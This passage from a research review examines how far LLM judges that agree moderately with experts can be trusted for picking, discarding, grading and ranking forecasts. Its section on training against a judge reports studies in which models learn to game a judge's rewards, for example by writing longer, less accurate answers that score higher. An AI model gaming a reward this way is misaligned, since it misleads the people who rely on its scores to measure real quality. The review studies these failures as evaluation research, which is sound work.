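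The same multiplication works for any number of candidates, so a judge should achieve a share r of the gain from a perfect choice over a random one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measured this share for five judges choosing among four answers to each of about 500 prompts. It ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, whose scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.23, to 69% for GPT-5.2, whose scores correlated at 0.70. All five shares were within six percentage points of what the formula predicts.

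Those correlations are between answers to the same prompt. In the paper's main test, with 5,000 prompts, the judge's correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. It captured 21% of the possible gain and found the best of four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a pilot with 24 prompts, where all the candidates came from one model, a judge with an overall correlation of 0.70 captured 2% of the gain. If a reported 0.45 pools many questions, the figures above are probably too optimistic for choosing among forecasts on one question.

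*Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges were less accurate at picking a research agent's one sound run from a group than from a pair. Part of that drop comes from having more options, since a random guess is right 50% of the time with one flawed alternative but only 13% to 20% of the time with four to seven.

### Discarding the weakest

The same judge is much more useful for identifying forecasts that are unlikely to be among the best. Of the 100 forecasts it ranks lowest out of 1,000, only about one is in the expert's top 100. A judge with moderate agreement still often confuses good forecasts with very good ones.

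How many to discard depends on what a lost forecast costs. At ten minutes of expert reading per forecast:

| Lowest-ranked forecasts discarded | Expert time saved | Forecasts lost from the expert's top 100 | Hours saved per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 hours | 1 | 17 |
| 200 | 33 hours | 3 | 10 |
| 300 | 50 hours | 7 | 7 |
| 500 | 83 hours | 18 | 4.6 |

Discarding at random would save only 1.7 hours per excellent forecast lost. If an excellent forecast is worth about five hours of an expert's time, discarding 300 is clearly worthwhile. Discarding another 200 is not, because it would save 33 hours but lose about 11 more excellent forecasts, which is only three hours saved per loss. If one forecast in the pile might warn of an epidemic, nobody should discard anything based on this judge's ratings. Experts can still use the ratings to decide what to read first, which loses nothing if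 they eventually read everything. If they run out of time after 300 forecasts, they will have found about 63 of the best 100, compared with 30 in a random order.

Spot checks can show whether the judge performs as expected. If an expert reads 60 randomly chosen discards and finds no excellent forecasts, the true share of excellent forecasts among the discards is probably below 5%. A pile of 300 could still contain up to 15, so a check this small can rule out only a large loss. Some checks should target short forecasts, since a judge that favours length will discard concise ones. Otherwise, triage may work better than the table suggests, because weak forecasts seem easier to recognise than excellent ones.

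Thelwall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about grant applications. They suggest using models to help identify the weakest applications or to replace one of several initial reviewers, but not to replace the final panel. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" already uses models to find applications that are unlikely to succeed, and people check the rejections. The British data support keeping the panel. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' mean scores, but 0.17 with those of panel members, who saw only the shortlist. The panel members agreed with one another more than the reviewers did (0.38 against 0.24), so noisier human scores don't explain the drop.

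Whether to act on the judge's top picks also depends on how much a good pick gains and a bad one loses. Suppose that acting on a forecast in the expert's top tenth gains G and acting on any other loses C. Using the judge's top tenth is worthwhile on average if 0.30G is more than 0.70C, so the gain must be more than about 2.3 times the loss. For forecasts picked at random, it must be more than nine times the loss. A newsletter that recommends forecasts to read easily meets the 2.3 threshold, because a dull recommendation wastes only a minute of a reader's time. A health ministry that moves its vaccine stocks based on one forecast probably doesn't meet it.

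### Grading a person

A judge with this level of agreement should not decide a forecaster's grade on a single forecast. If the pass mark is the average score, the judge and the expert disagree on whether a forecast passes about 35% of the time, so a forecaster who failed would have good grounds for an appeal.

Reports also should not present the judge's score as if an expert had given it. Suppose expert scores on a scale from 5 to 25 average 15, with a standard deviation of 4. Before the judge scores a forecast, the best 95% range for the expert's score is about 7 to 23. If the judge then scores the forecast one standard deviation above its own average, the range becomes 10 to 24, which is only 12% narrower. A report should therefore label the score as the judge's and give this range beside it.

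### Training or searching against the judge

All these calculations assume that the forecasts resemble those in the validation study. That assumption can fail when researchers train a model to get high scores from the judge or have a program search for instructions that raise the scores.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Training can raise the score by improving quality or by exploiting bias. In a hypothetical example, a judge adds one point for every 100 extra words. The validation sample contains only forecasts of 140 to 160 words, so the length bias changes scores by at most 0.2 points and hardly affects the correlation. A model trained on the judge's scores can gain five points by writing 650 words, without improving its reasoning.

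A bias that adds the same amount to every score would be harmless here. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that such a bias can't make the judge's score rise while true quality falls. If that happens during training, the model has learned to write in a way that the judge overrates.

Picking the best of several ordinary outputs is a much milder form of optimisation. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges picked the best of 4 to 40 responses, and a different model graded the winners. The gain over a single response grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with forty. If scores were normally distributed and the judges' correlation with the grader stayed constant, the gain would have grown 2.1-fold, and it actually grew 2.2-fold. So the judges were apparently as reliable on the responses they rated highest as on the others, though the grader may have shared some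 of their preferences.

A judge's verdicts can become less reliable when they are used to train a model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, rewarding answers that a judge considered to meet a list of criteria. They compared the judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three stronger models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two training judges, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. Early in training, all three panel models rejected 39% of the criteria for which GPT-4o-mini had newly given credit. By the end, they rejected 65%.

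With a better judge, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But the rubric was still a problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric and the original model's when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A forecasting rubric that gives credit for each scenario or source mentioned could easily have the same effect.

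The clearest evidence that raising an LLM judge's ratings can reduce accuracy comes from claims that researchers could check exactly. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had models predict how changes to a neural network's design or training settings would affect its performance, which published tables list for every combination. An optimiser searched for instructions and workflows that raised an LLM judge's ratings of novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three models tested, on both sets of tables, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. This was a single search, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other cases.

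### What people found when they checked

Few studies that optimise against a judge of ideas or predictions have people check the results, and some of those checks don't test the improvement itself. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write long-term research proposals from the titles of projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. An LLM judge provided the reward by scoring each proposal's feasibility, relevance and distance from earlier work.

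Two other LLM judges then compared the proposals with reference proposals, which a model had reconstructed from records of the funded projects. SciJudge, a model trained to predict citations, preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's proposal in 0.5% of cases before that model was trained and 30% after. On originality, GPT-5.1 preferred it in 2.5% of cases before training and 56% after.

To check the LLM judges, two experienced researchers judged 33 pairs of proposals. SciJudge agreed with them 77% of the time on likely impact, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them 72% of the time on originality. But the pairs mixed proposals from the trained model, an untrained model and GPT-4.1, and the paper doesn't report the researchers' verdicts for each model separately. The LLM judges almost always rejected the untrained model's proposals, so much of the agreement may come from easy cases. The check is some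 evidence that the LLM judges are reasonable, but it doesn't show that the researchers also saw the improvement from training.

Kargupta and colleagues also trained a version with an extra reward for exploratory steps, and its originality score was even higher, at 62%. But one of its proposals gives some reason for caution. When they examined it, they found a distinctive idea alongside precise statistics that nobody could verify.

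Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) ran a much better test in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans, with a copy of the original model as the judge. Then 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time overall, but only 36% of the time on feasibility and 44% on clarity.

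A noisy judge can still produce real improvement, though here the researchers had taken precautions, including a limit of 750 words per plan and regular checks by a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. After about 120 training steps, the training judge's scores kept rising while Claude's diverged from them, and the researchers used the version from step 100. Claude had also rated the plans as increasingly wasteful of money and effort, while the training judge rated them as improving. The experts' complaints about feasibility suggest that Claude's ratings were right. But even a panel of strong judges that included Claude agreed only modestly with the experts on individual plans, with a Cohen's κ of 0.30.

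Human checks have been most favourable where the reward was based on real papers or experimental results. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict a paper's main insight from two earlier papers it built on. The judge rewarded similarity to the actual insight, so polished writing alone would score poorly. A separate judge preferred the trained model's predictions to the original model's 71% of the time, and two PhD students who rated 30 pairs preferred them 90% of the time. The sample is small, but the improvement was at least as clear to people as to the judge. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) reports a similar result for HARPA, a system whose reward model learned from the results of earlier experiments. People rated its hypotheses as more feasible and better grounded than those of a strong alternative.

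By contrast, in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), who created SciJudge, used a smaller version of it to train a model to propose research ideas. Other LLMs preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's about 80% of the time. No person compared the ideas or carried out the proposed research, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

A judge that sees the real answer can have a different weakness. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), the judge saw the abstract of the real paper while scoring a generated idea, and unfilled placeholders in the idea prompted the judge to fill them in. The researchers refined the judge using 177 expert-labelled examples from several training runs. A sample of ordinary ideas might never have contained this flaw. Anyone who trains a forecaster against a judge should likewise have experts score forecasts from the trained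 model, because a correlation of 0.45 measured before training may no longer hold.

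## Can it support comparisons between models or methods?

Most people who score forecasts with an LLM judge want to know which model or method is better. They compare averages over many forecasts, and a judge that is often wrong about individual forecasts can still get the averages right. But an item-level correlation of 0.45 doesn't guarantee accurate averages.

Suppose the differences between models account for 10% of the variance in both the judge's and the experts' scores, and the judge reproduces those differences exactly. If the judge and the experts correlate at 0.39 on forecasts by the same model, their item-level correlation is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.39 = 0.45. Averaging 100 forecasts per model divides the within-model part by 100, and the correlation between the averages rises to

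(0.10 + 0.0035) / (0.10 + 0.009) = 0.95

Now suppose that the judge's averages for the models are unrelated to the experts' averages, but its scores correlate with theirs at 0.50 on forecasts by the same model. The item-level correlation is again 0.45 (0.90 × 0.50), but the correlation between averages of 100 forecasts is only 0.04. This judge would help somewhat in sorting one model's forecasts but would be useless for ranking models.

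### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Write Q for the average score that experts would give a model's forecasts, and b for the judge's bias, its average tendency to overrate that model, perhaps because it likes the model's style. The rest of the judge's error varies from forecast to forecast with a standard deviation of σ. If the judge scores n forecasts by each of two models, A and B, then

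judged difference = (Q_A − Q_B) + (b_A − b_B) + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The typical size of the error (the square root of its average square) is

√((b_A − b_B)² + 2σ²/n)

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same. A judge that is equally lenient towards both models does not bias the comparison, because b_A and b_B cancel.

In a hypothetical example, two LLM judges score models A and B on a scale from 0 to 10. Experts would give A an average of 4.2 and B 4.0. Each judge's random error has a standard deviation of 1, roughly the spread of the differences between judge and humans in CUSP. One judge is unbiased, and the other favours B by 0.3 points.

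| Forecasts per model | Standard deviation of the noise | Unbiased judge ranks A first | Biased judge ranks A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 84% | 31% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | over 99.9% | 1% |

Scoring more forecasts with the biased judge makes the wrong ranking more certain. A confidence interval around the judged difference doesn't reveal the error, because it narrows around the wrong value.

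Bias also limits the correlation between averages. If the judge's biases have a variance of 0.05 across models, real differences in quality have a variance of 0.10, and the two are unrelated, the correlation can't exceed √(0.10/0.15), or about 0.82, however many forecasts the judge scores.

### How much averaging helps in practice

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had ten AI models plan simulated chemistry experiments. Each model had five rounds to work out which of 20 mechanisms explained a reaction. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored several steps of the written reasoning from 0 to 2. One step was predictive reasoning, which is close to forecasting because the model has to predict how the proposed experiment would turn out under each mechanism. The judges also scored whether the experiment tested the difference that the model had identified.

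Two researchers with chemistry expertise independently scored 60 pieces of reasoning, six per model. The table gives Spearman's ρ.

| | Between the experts | First expert and judges | Second expert and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive reasoning, single pieces | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Predictive reasoning, model averages | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Experiment design, single pieces | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
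| Experiment design, model averages | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

On predictive reasoning, averaging six pieces per model turned moderate agreement into close agreement. On experiment design, averaging also raised the judges' agreement with the experts, but it lowered the experts' agreement with each other. One likely reason is that the models were hard to tell apart on design. Of the 48 pieces not written by the judges' own models, 21 got full marks from both judges, and the judges never both gave a 0. When the real differences between models are small, six pieces per model are too few to average out the noise.

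With only ten models, all these averages are uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.99 for the 0.86 and −0.12 to 0.88 for the 0.58. More reasoning from the same ten models would reduce the noise in each average, but there would still be only ten models to rank.

The two judges agreed almost perfectly about the models' experiment design, with a ρ of 0.98 on a larger sample of 40 pieces per model. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two judges one uses, but weak evidence that experts would agree with it, since the judges may share a bias.

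The same caution applies to a result from Yu and colleagues, who scored research ideas for originality and, separately, for methodological novelty. They based the novelty score on a comparison with published papers. Across 2,708 ideas, the two scores correlated at 0.35. The correlation was 0.44 after averaging the scores for ideas that one method had generated for one topic with one underlying model. It was 0.79 across 14 overall averages, one for each combination of seven methods and two underlying models.

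But the same three LLMs produced both scores, and no expert rated these ideas. The novelty judge's correlation of 0.39 with experts was measured on individual ideas from a different set, so nobody knows whether experts would rank the 14 averages in the same order.

Averaging can also strengthen a correlation that has nothing to do with merit. Novelty was almost unrelated to clarity across single ideas (−0.08), but the correlation across the 14 averages was −0.56. The methods with more novel ideas tended to have less clear descriptions of them. Even a slight bias against unclear writing could therefore affect a judge's ranking of methods much more than its effect on single ideas would suggest.

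### A high correlation with one bad mistake

*FindLink* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with three human reviewers on 12 systems that answer questions about cancer research. The judge and the reviewers scored each system's answers to the same 24 questions from 0 to 5. Their average scores for the 12 systems were closely correlated (ρ = 0.93, Pearson r = 0.96), and the judge ranked the top four systems in the same order as the reviewers.

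The judge was badly wrong about Hunyuan-7B. The reviewers gave it an average of 3.48, which put it fifth, but the judge gave it 2.25, which tied it for eighth. The reviewers scored it 1.56 points above GLM-4-9B, while the judge scored it 0.25 points below. Chance is unlikely to explain the 1.23-point gap between Hunyuan's two averages. Even if the judge's and reviewers' scores for one answer differed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average difference over 24 questions would have a standard error of about 0.4, a third of that gap. Scoring more questions didn't raise the judge's average for Hunyuan, which was 2.17 on a larger set of 120.

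The overall correlation is high despite this partly because three systems were very weak, averaging about 1 or less from both the judge and the reviewers. Without them, the Pearson correlation falls from 0.96 to 0.83. A developer choosing among small open models based on the judge's scores would have rejected one of the best, even though the judge had been validated with a correlation above 0.9.

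The judge's ranking of the top systems also depended on which questions were used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was well ahead of Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.4-mini on the 24 questions, but GPT-5.4-mini was ahead of the other two on the 120. The 24 questions were enough to separate strong systems from very weak ones, but not to rank the strong ones reliably.

### Two judges with different winners

Ajith and colleagues tested whether PreScience's ranking of forecasting models depends on the judge. They had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each give LACER scores on 1,000 papers. These scores measure how similar a predicted abstract is to the real one.

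| Forecasts from | GPT-5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an earlier influential paper | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| GPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.11 | 4.60 |
| o3 | 5.50 | 4.67 |
| GPT-5 | 5.66 | 4.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.39 | 4.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.04 | 4.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.04 | 4.55 |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 | 9.79 |

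They report a Pearson correlation of 0.97 between the two columns and conclude that their main comparisons don't depend much on the judge. But the first and last rows are reference points, not forecasts, and the paraphrase scores more than four points above every model. Any judge that recognises a paraphrase will produce a high correlation. On the eight models alone, the correlation is 0.76.

The judges also disagree about which model is best. GPT-5 ranks itself first, 0.27 points ahead of GPT-5.1, while Claude Opus ranks GPT-5.1 first and GPT-5 fourth. This disagreement may mean little, because Claude's scores for the top four models are within 0.09 points of one another, and the 95% interval for an average in the benchmark's main results is about ±0.06.

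The two judges both ranked every OpenAI model except GPT-4o above both Claude models. One of the judges was Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked itself sixth of the eight models. The table therefore supports the claim that OpenAI's newer models predicted these abstracts better than the Claude models did, but not that GPT-5 was the best.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge's preference for its own model's writing is a bias that doesn't average out. This bias is hard to measure because the judge may rate its own model highly when that model really is better.

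One solution is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, with or without a rubric. In longer conversations with simulated patients, the effect was about half as large.

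An LLM judge may favor its own output because it shares the output's errors, as well as because the style is familiar. A model that wrongly treats a drug as safe will recommend it and then, as the judge, approve the recommendation. Similarly, a model that overestimates the chance of an election upset could approve its own inflated forecast. Both kinds of favoritism distort the ranking.

LLM judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models and never let a model judge its own answers. Counting a tie as half a win, Qwen answers won 62.0% of comparisons when the judge was a Qwen model and 54.4% when it came from one of the other three families. That difference is 7.6 percentage points, and across the four families it ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

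The Qwen and Yi families had equal lifts. Comparing how one judge treats different families would have misleadingly shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

The average lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard. The lift remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human judgments of the answers' quality. Much of it seems to arise because text from a judge's own model family is more predictable to that judge. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

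Other studies have found smaller or inconsistent effects. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to adjust for quality and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B rated its own lower. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges raised their own families' win rates by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable effect in any of three model families after adjusting for human scores. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern, and its comparisons between models were stable across judges.

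Differences in the task may explain some of this. Deciding whether an answer endangers a child probably depends less on a judge's taste than ranking eight competent answers does. Scoring a forecast's reasoning seems closer to the ranking task, so the bias may affect those scores too.

Few validation samples for forecasts could show whether a judge favours models from its own company. In CUSP, for example, the judge and both models in the human check came from OpenAI, so there were no other company's models to compare.

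### Which comparisons are safe

A comparison is safest when the gap between the judge's scores is large, because only a large bias could reverse it. In FindLink, 46 of the 66 pairs of systems were more than 0.65 points apart on the judge's scores, and the reviewers ordered all 46 the same way as the judge. They agreed with the judge on only 14 of the 20 closer pairs. The 0.65 cutoff comes from the same data and won't carry over to other scales. A small gap is not evidence that two systems are equally good, as Hunyuan and GLM show.

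Even if a study reports only the average size of the judge's errors, readers can roughly check whether bias could explain a difference between models. The judge's bias towards a model can't exceed its average absolute error on that model's forecasts. In Prophet Arena this error was 0.42 points across all models, so if two models are typical, bias can shift the difference between their scores by at most 0.84 points. GPT-5's average score was 1.20 points above Llama 4 Scout's, so bias probably doesn't explain that ranking, but it could explain a lead of 0.2 points.

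Using several judges helps if they come from different families. Suppose a panel has one judge from each of four families, and each judge favours models from its own family by 6.7 points. Averaging the judges' scores then lifts all four families by about 1.7 points, so comparisons among them are fair. A model from a fifth family gets no lift, which puts it at a disadvantage larger than the median gap of 1.09 points between adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten. It is better to choose judges from outside all the families being compared, if possible. No panel removes a preference that all its judges share, such as a liking for detail.

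Comparisons are also safer when the forecasts are similar in style and length, because the judge's biases then mostly cancel. Two versions of one model with the same prompt and word limit are a good example. But such versions are often close in quality too, so the remaining bias may still be larger than the difference in quality.

Comparing methods is riskier when one method changes the features that the rubric rewards. Kuroki and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to carry out the four reasoning steps on which the judges scored them. The average score for predictive reasoning rose for all nine models tested, so a comparison based on those scores would clearly favor the new prompt. But the models' accuracy at identifying the mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

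Yu and colleagues' method beat a single plain prompt on novelty by 1.27 points with one underlying model and 1.86 with another. Against a rival ideation system, it was 0.25 points behind with the first model and 0.16 ahead with the second. They claim an advantage only over the plain prompt, which is the right way to read scores from a judge whose agreement with experts is 0.39.

Rankings of very few systems need the most caution because the judge can easily get them right by luck. With three systems, a judge that guesses at random will match the experts' order one time in six. With two, it will match half the time, and a correlation between the systems' average scores is uninformative. A team comparing its new forecaster with its old one therefore needs experts to score forecasts from both, and can't rely on a validation study of other models.

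## How can agreement be improved, or the judge's scores be corrected with expert ratings?

If an LLM judge agrees only moderately with experts, researchers can try to improve the judge or use a small set of expert ratings to correct its average scores.

Higher agreement doesn't always mean better judgment. A judge may agree more because it notices flaws it used to miss, or because it has picked up the experts' habits, such as a liking for long rationales. In an invented example, a judge's scores correlate at 0.45 with experts' ratings and at 0.50 with length, and the ratings correlate with length at 0.62, as in the ACE tournament. If researchers subtract the part of the judge's score that length predicts, its correlation with the experts falls to

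(0.45 − 0.50 × 0.62) / √(1 − 0.50²) = 0.16

If length is unrelated to accuracy, the same step raises the judge's correlation with accuracy by 15%, but a validation study against expert ratings would show a large drop in agreement.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this kind of correction on real data. In a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated with human scores at 0.79, and removing its preference for length made the judge worse at finding the summaries that people rated highest. The correction helped only where length was unrelated to the human verdicts.

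### Rubrics and expert guidance

Switching to a stronger model often raises agreement, as the gap between the best and worst judges in InsightPro suggests. Another approach is to tell the judge more precisely what to look for. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in steps on 45 research reports, each scored by two subject experts. Five LLM judges scored the reports with no rubric, then on broad dimensions, then on 101 small rubric items, and finally on the same items with a guidance note for each topic. The last column gives Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement among the five judges. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only by chance.

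| What the judges used | Average ρ with experts | Standard deviation of ρ across judges | Agreement among judges (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 101 items | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 101 items and expert guidance | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The two experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.74.

Splitting the dimensions into 101 items lowered the average correlation by 0.03. With 45 reports, that difference is too small to mean much, but the extra detail clearly didn't bring a large gain. One likely reason is that a total of many small items gives weight to things experts barely consider when they judge a whole report. The five correlations did move closer together, so the choice of judge mattered less.

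The guidance notes helped much more. For each topic, an expert listed what an adequate report should contain, as statements a reader could check against the text, and a second expert reviewed the list. The improvement in agreement seems to reflect better judgment, because the notes supply knowledge the judges may have lacked. If the notes mainly recorded the raters' own preferences, the judges would be closer to imitating the raters.

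Forecasting researchers could do the same. For the tram forecast, the note might say that the certifying office sent back the paperwork for the region's last two lines. An expert has to write only one note per question, so if 23 models answer the question, the judge can use the same note to grade all 23 forecasts. The expert should write it before the outcome is known, so that hindsight doesn't affect it. The judge's instructions should also allow it to reward a good argument that isn't in the note, since a forecast may include something the expert missed.

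Rubrics improve agreement on some tasks but not others. In the benchmark of long documents by Chen and colleagues, adding a rubric raised the share of research report pairs that GPT-5.2 ordered as experts did from 47% to 71%. But it lowered GPT-5.2's agreement with experts on which of two systematic reviews was more insightful from 41% to 39%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agreement rose from 59% to 72% on the research reports and fell from 46% to 39% on the systematic reviews. Part of the gain on research reports may come from fewer ties, because scores built from several criteria tie less often and the measure counts a tie as a miss unless the experts also tied the pair.

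### The rating scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They measured agreement with a form of the intraclass correlation that falls when one side is more lenient or when the two sides order the items differently. The correlation between the average human score and the average LLM score was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10, and 0.840 from 0 to 100.

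These differences are small, and they may reflect how raters use numbers rather than how well they judge. The best scale also varied. For open-ended chatbot answers, agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 on the shortest scale and 0.470 on the longest. With only 25 items per benchmark, chance could easily explain these gaps. Trying another scale takes little effort, but it is unlikely to raise a correlation from 0.45 to 0.7.

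The study is more useful as a warning that researchers should validate a judge again if they change its scale. When the same LLM scored the same open-ended answers on all three scales, agreement between its scores averaged only 0.74, compared with 0.95 when it judged whether sentences were toxic.

### Using the whole distribution of scores

Before an LLM writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Researchers usually keep only the most likely score, which discards information. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 5% to a 3, 55% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 for one forecast, and 40%, 55% and 5% for another. Both forecasts get a 4, but their probability-weighted average scores are 4.35 and 3.65.

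*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods on pairs of chatbot answers for which people had chosen the better one. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately without writing out its reasoning, using the average raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

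Almost all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied 17% of the pairs, and a tie earned half a point. On those pairs, the average score was higher for the better answer 72% of the time, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points. Rounding had hidden these small differences in the judge's scoring. The improvement is real because nothing was fitted to the human verdicts.

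Asking the judge to reason before scoring can reduce the benefit of averaging its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. After writing an explanation, the judges put nearly all the probability on one score, so the average added little. When Wang and colleagues used averages, scoring without written reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, researchers can approximate the average by running the judge many times at a temperature above 0 and averaging the scores.

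### Averaging several judges

Averaging judges works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The standard was the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth about

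k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges this accurate would almost never be unanimously wrong.

On the first task, the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and an average of 67.5% across the nine judges. The panel was therefore clearly better than a judge picked at random. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, identifying the best judge requires human labels, and the best judge on the first task was not the best on the second.

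For scores rather than votes, suppose each judge correlates with the experts at r and the judges correlate with one another at c. If the judges' scores are equally spread out, the correlation between the average of k judges and the experts is

r / √(c + (1 − c)/k)

If each judge's scores correlate with the experts' at r = 0.45 and with each other judge's at c = 0.7, averaging three judges raises the correlation with the experts to 0.50, and averaging nine raises it to 0.53. If c were only 0.4, averaging nine would raise it to 0.66. Most of this gain is real, because averaging cancels each judge's quirks, but preferences that the judges share make up a larger part of the averaged score.

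Very large panels add little. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how closely a panel's verdicts matched the spread of human verdicts on similar language tasks. Thirty-two judges did about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people. The researchers also took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members to make the panel less alike. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the new members were less accurate on their own.

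### Comparing forecasts in pairs

An LLM judge may be able to pick the better of two forecasts even when it can't reliably decide whether one deserves a 3 or a 4. Koshkin, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *MARGEN* on 20 market reports written by an AI system. When the judge scored the reports one at a time from 1 to 10, its scores were bunched between 6.5 and 8.25. The researchers also had it compare every pair of reports, then scored each report by how often it won. These pairwise scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.6 with the average of two human reviewers, but with only 20 reports the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. The judge's two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.43, so the choice of method affects the results.

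Wang and colleagues found that ranking answers in pairs works better for strong judges than for weak ones. GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it ranked pairs and 88.0% accurate when it scored answers separately, using averages in both cases. On another benchmark, Prometheus 2, a small model built for judging, reached 81.6% when it scored answers separately but at most 75.4% when it ranked pairs.

The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of forecasts, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) notes. Five forecasts make ten pairs, but 1,000 make 499,500, and the judge should see each pair in both orders because order can affect its choice. Pairwise comparison is therefore most practical for choosing among a few forecasts on the same question. It doesn't show whether the winner is good, so a user who needs forecasts to meet a minimum standard still needs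 scores.

### Keeping the judge and correcting its average

The alternative is to accept a flawed judge and measure its error. This works when the goal is an average, such as how highly experts would rate a model's forecasts overall. The simplest version has four steps:

1. The judge scores every forecast.
2. Experts score a random sample of the same forecasts.
3. The researchers calculate how far the judge's average on the sample is above or below the experts' average.
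4. They subtract this difference from the judge's average over all the forecasts.

This method is called prediction-powered inference. If the sample is random, the corrected average is unbiased no matter how lenient or harsh the judge is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this holds for any sample size.

The corrected average is unbiased, but it can be imprecise, because subtracting the judge's average error also brings in the judge's random errors on the sample. If the judge's and experts' scores are equally spread out and the judge has scored very many forecasts, the variance of the corrected average is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the average from expert ratings alone, where r is the Pearson correlation between judge and experts. With r at 0.45, that ratio is 1.1, so the simple correction is slightly less precise than using the expert ratings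 alone.

The solution is to use only part of the correction. Write w for the weight on the judge:

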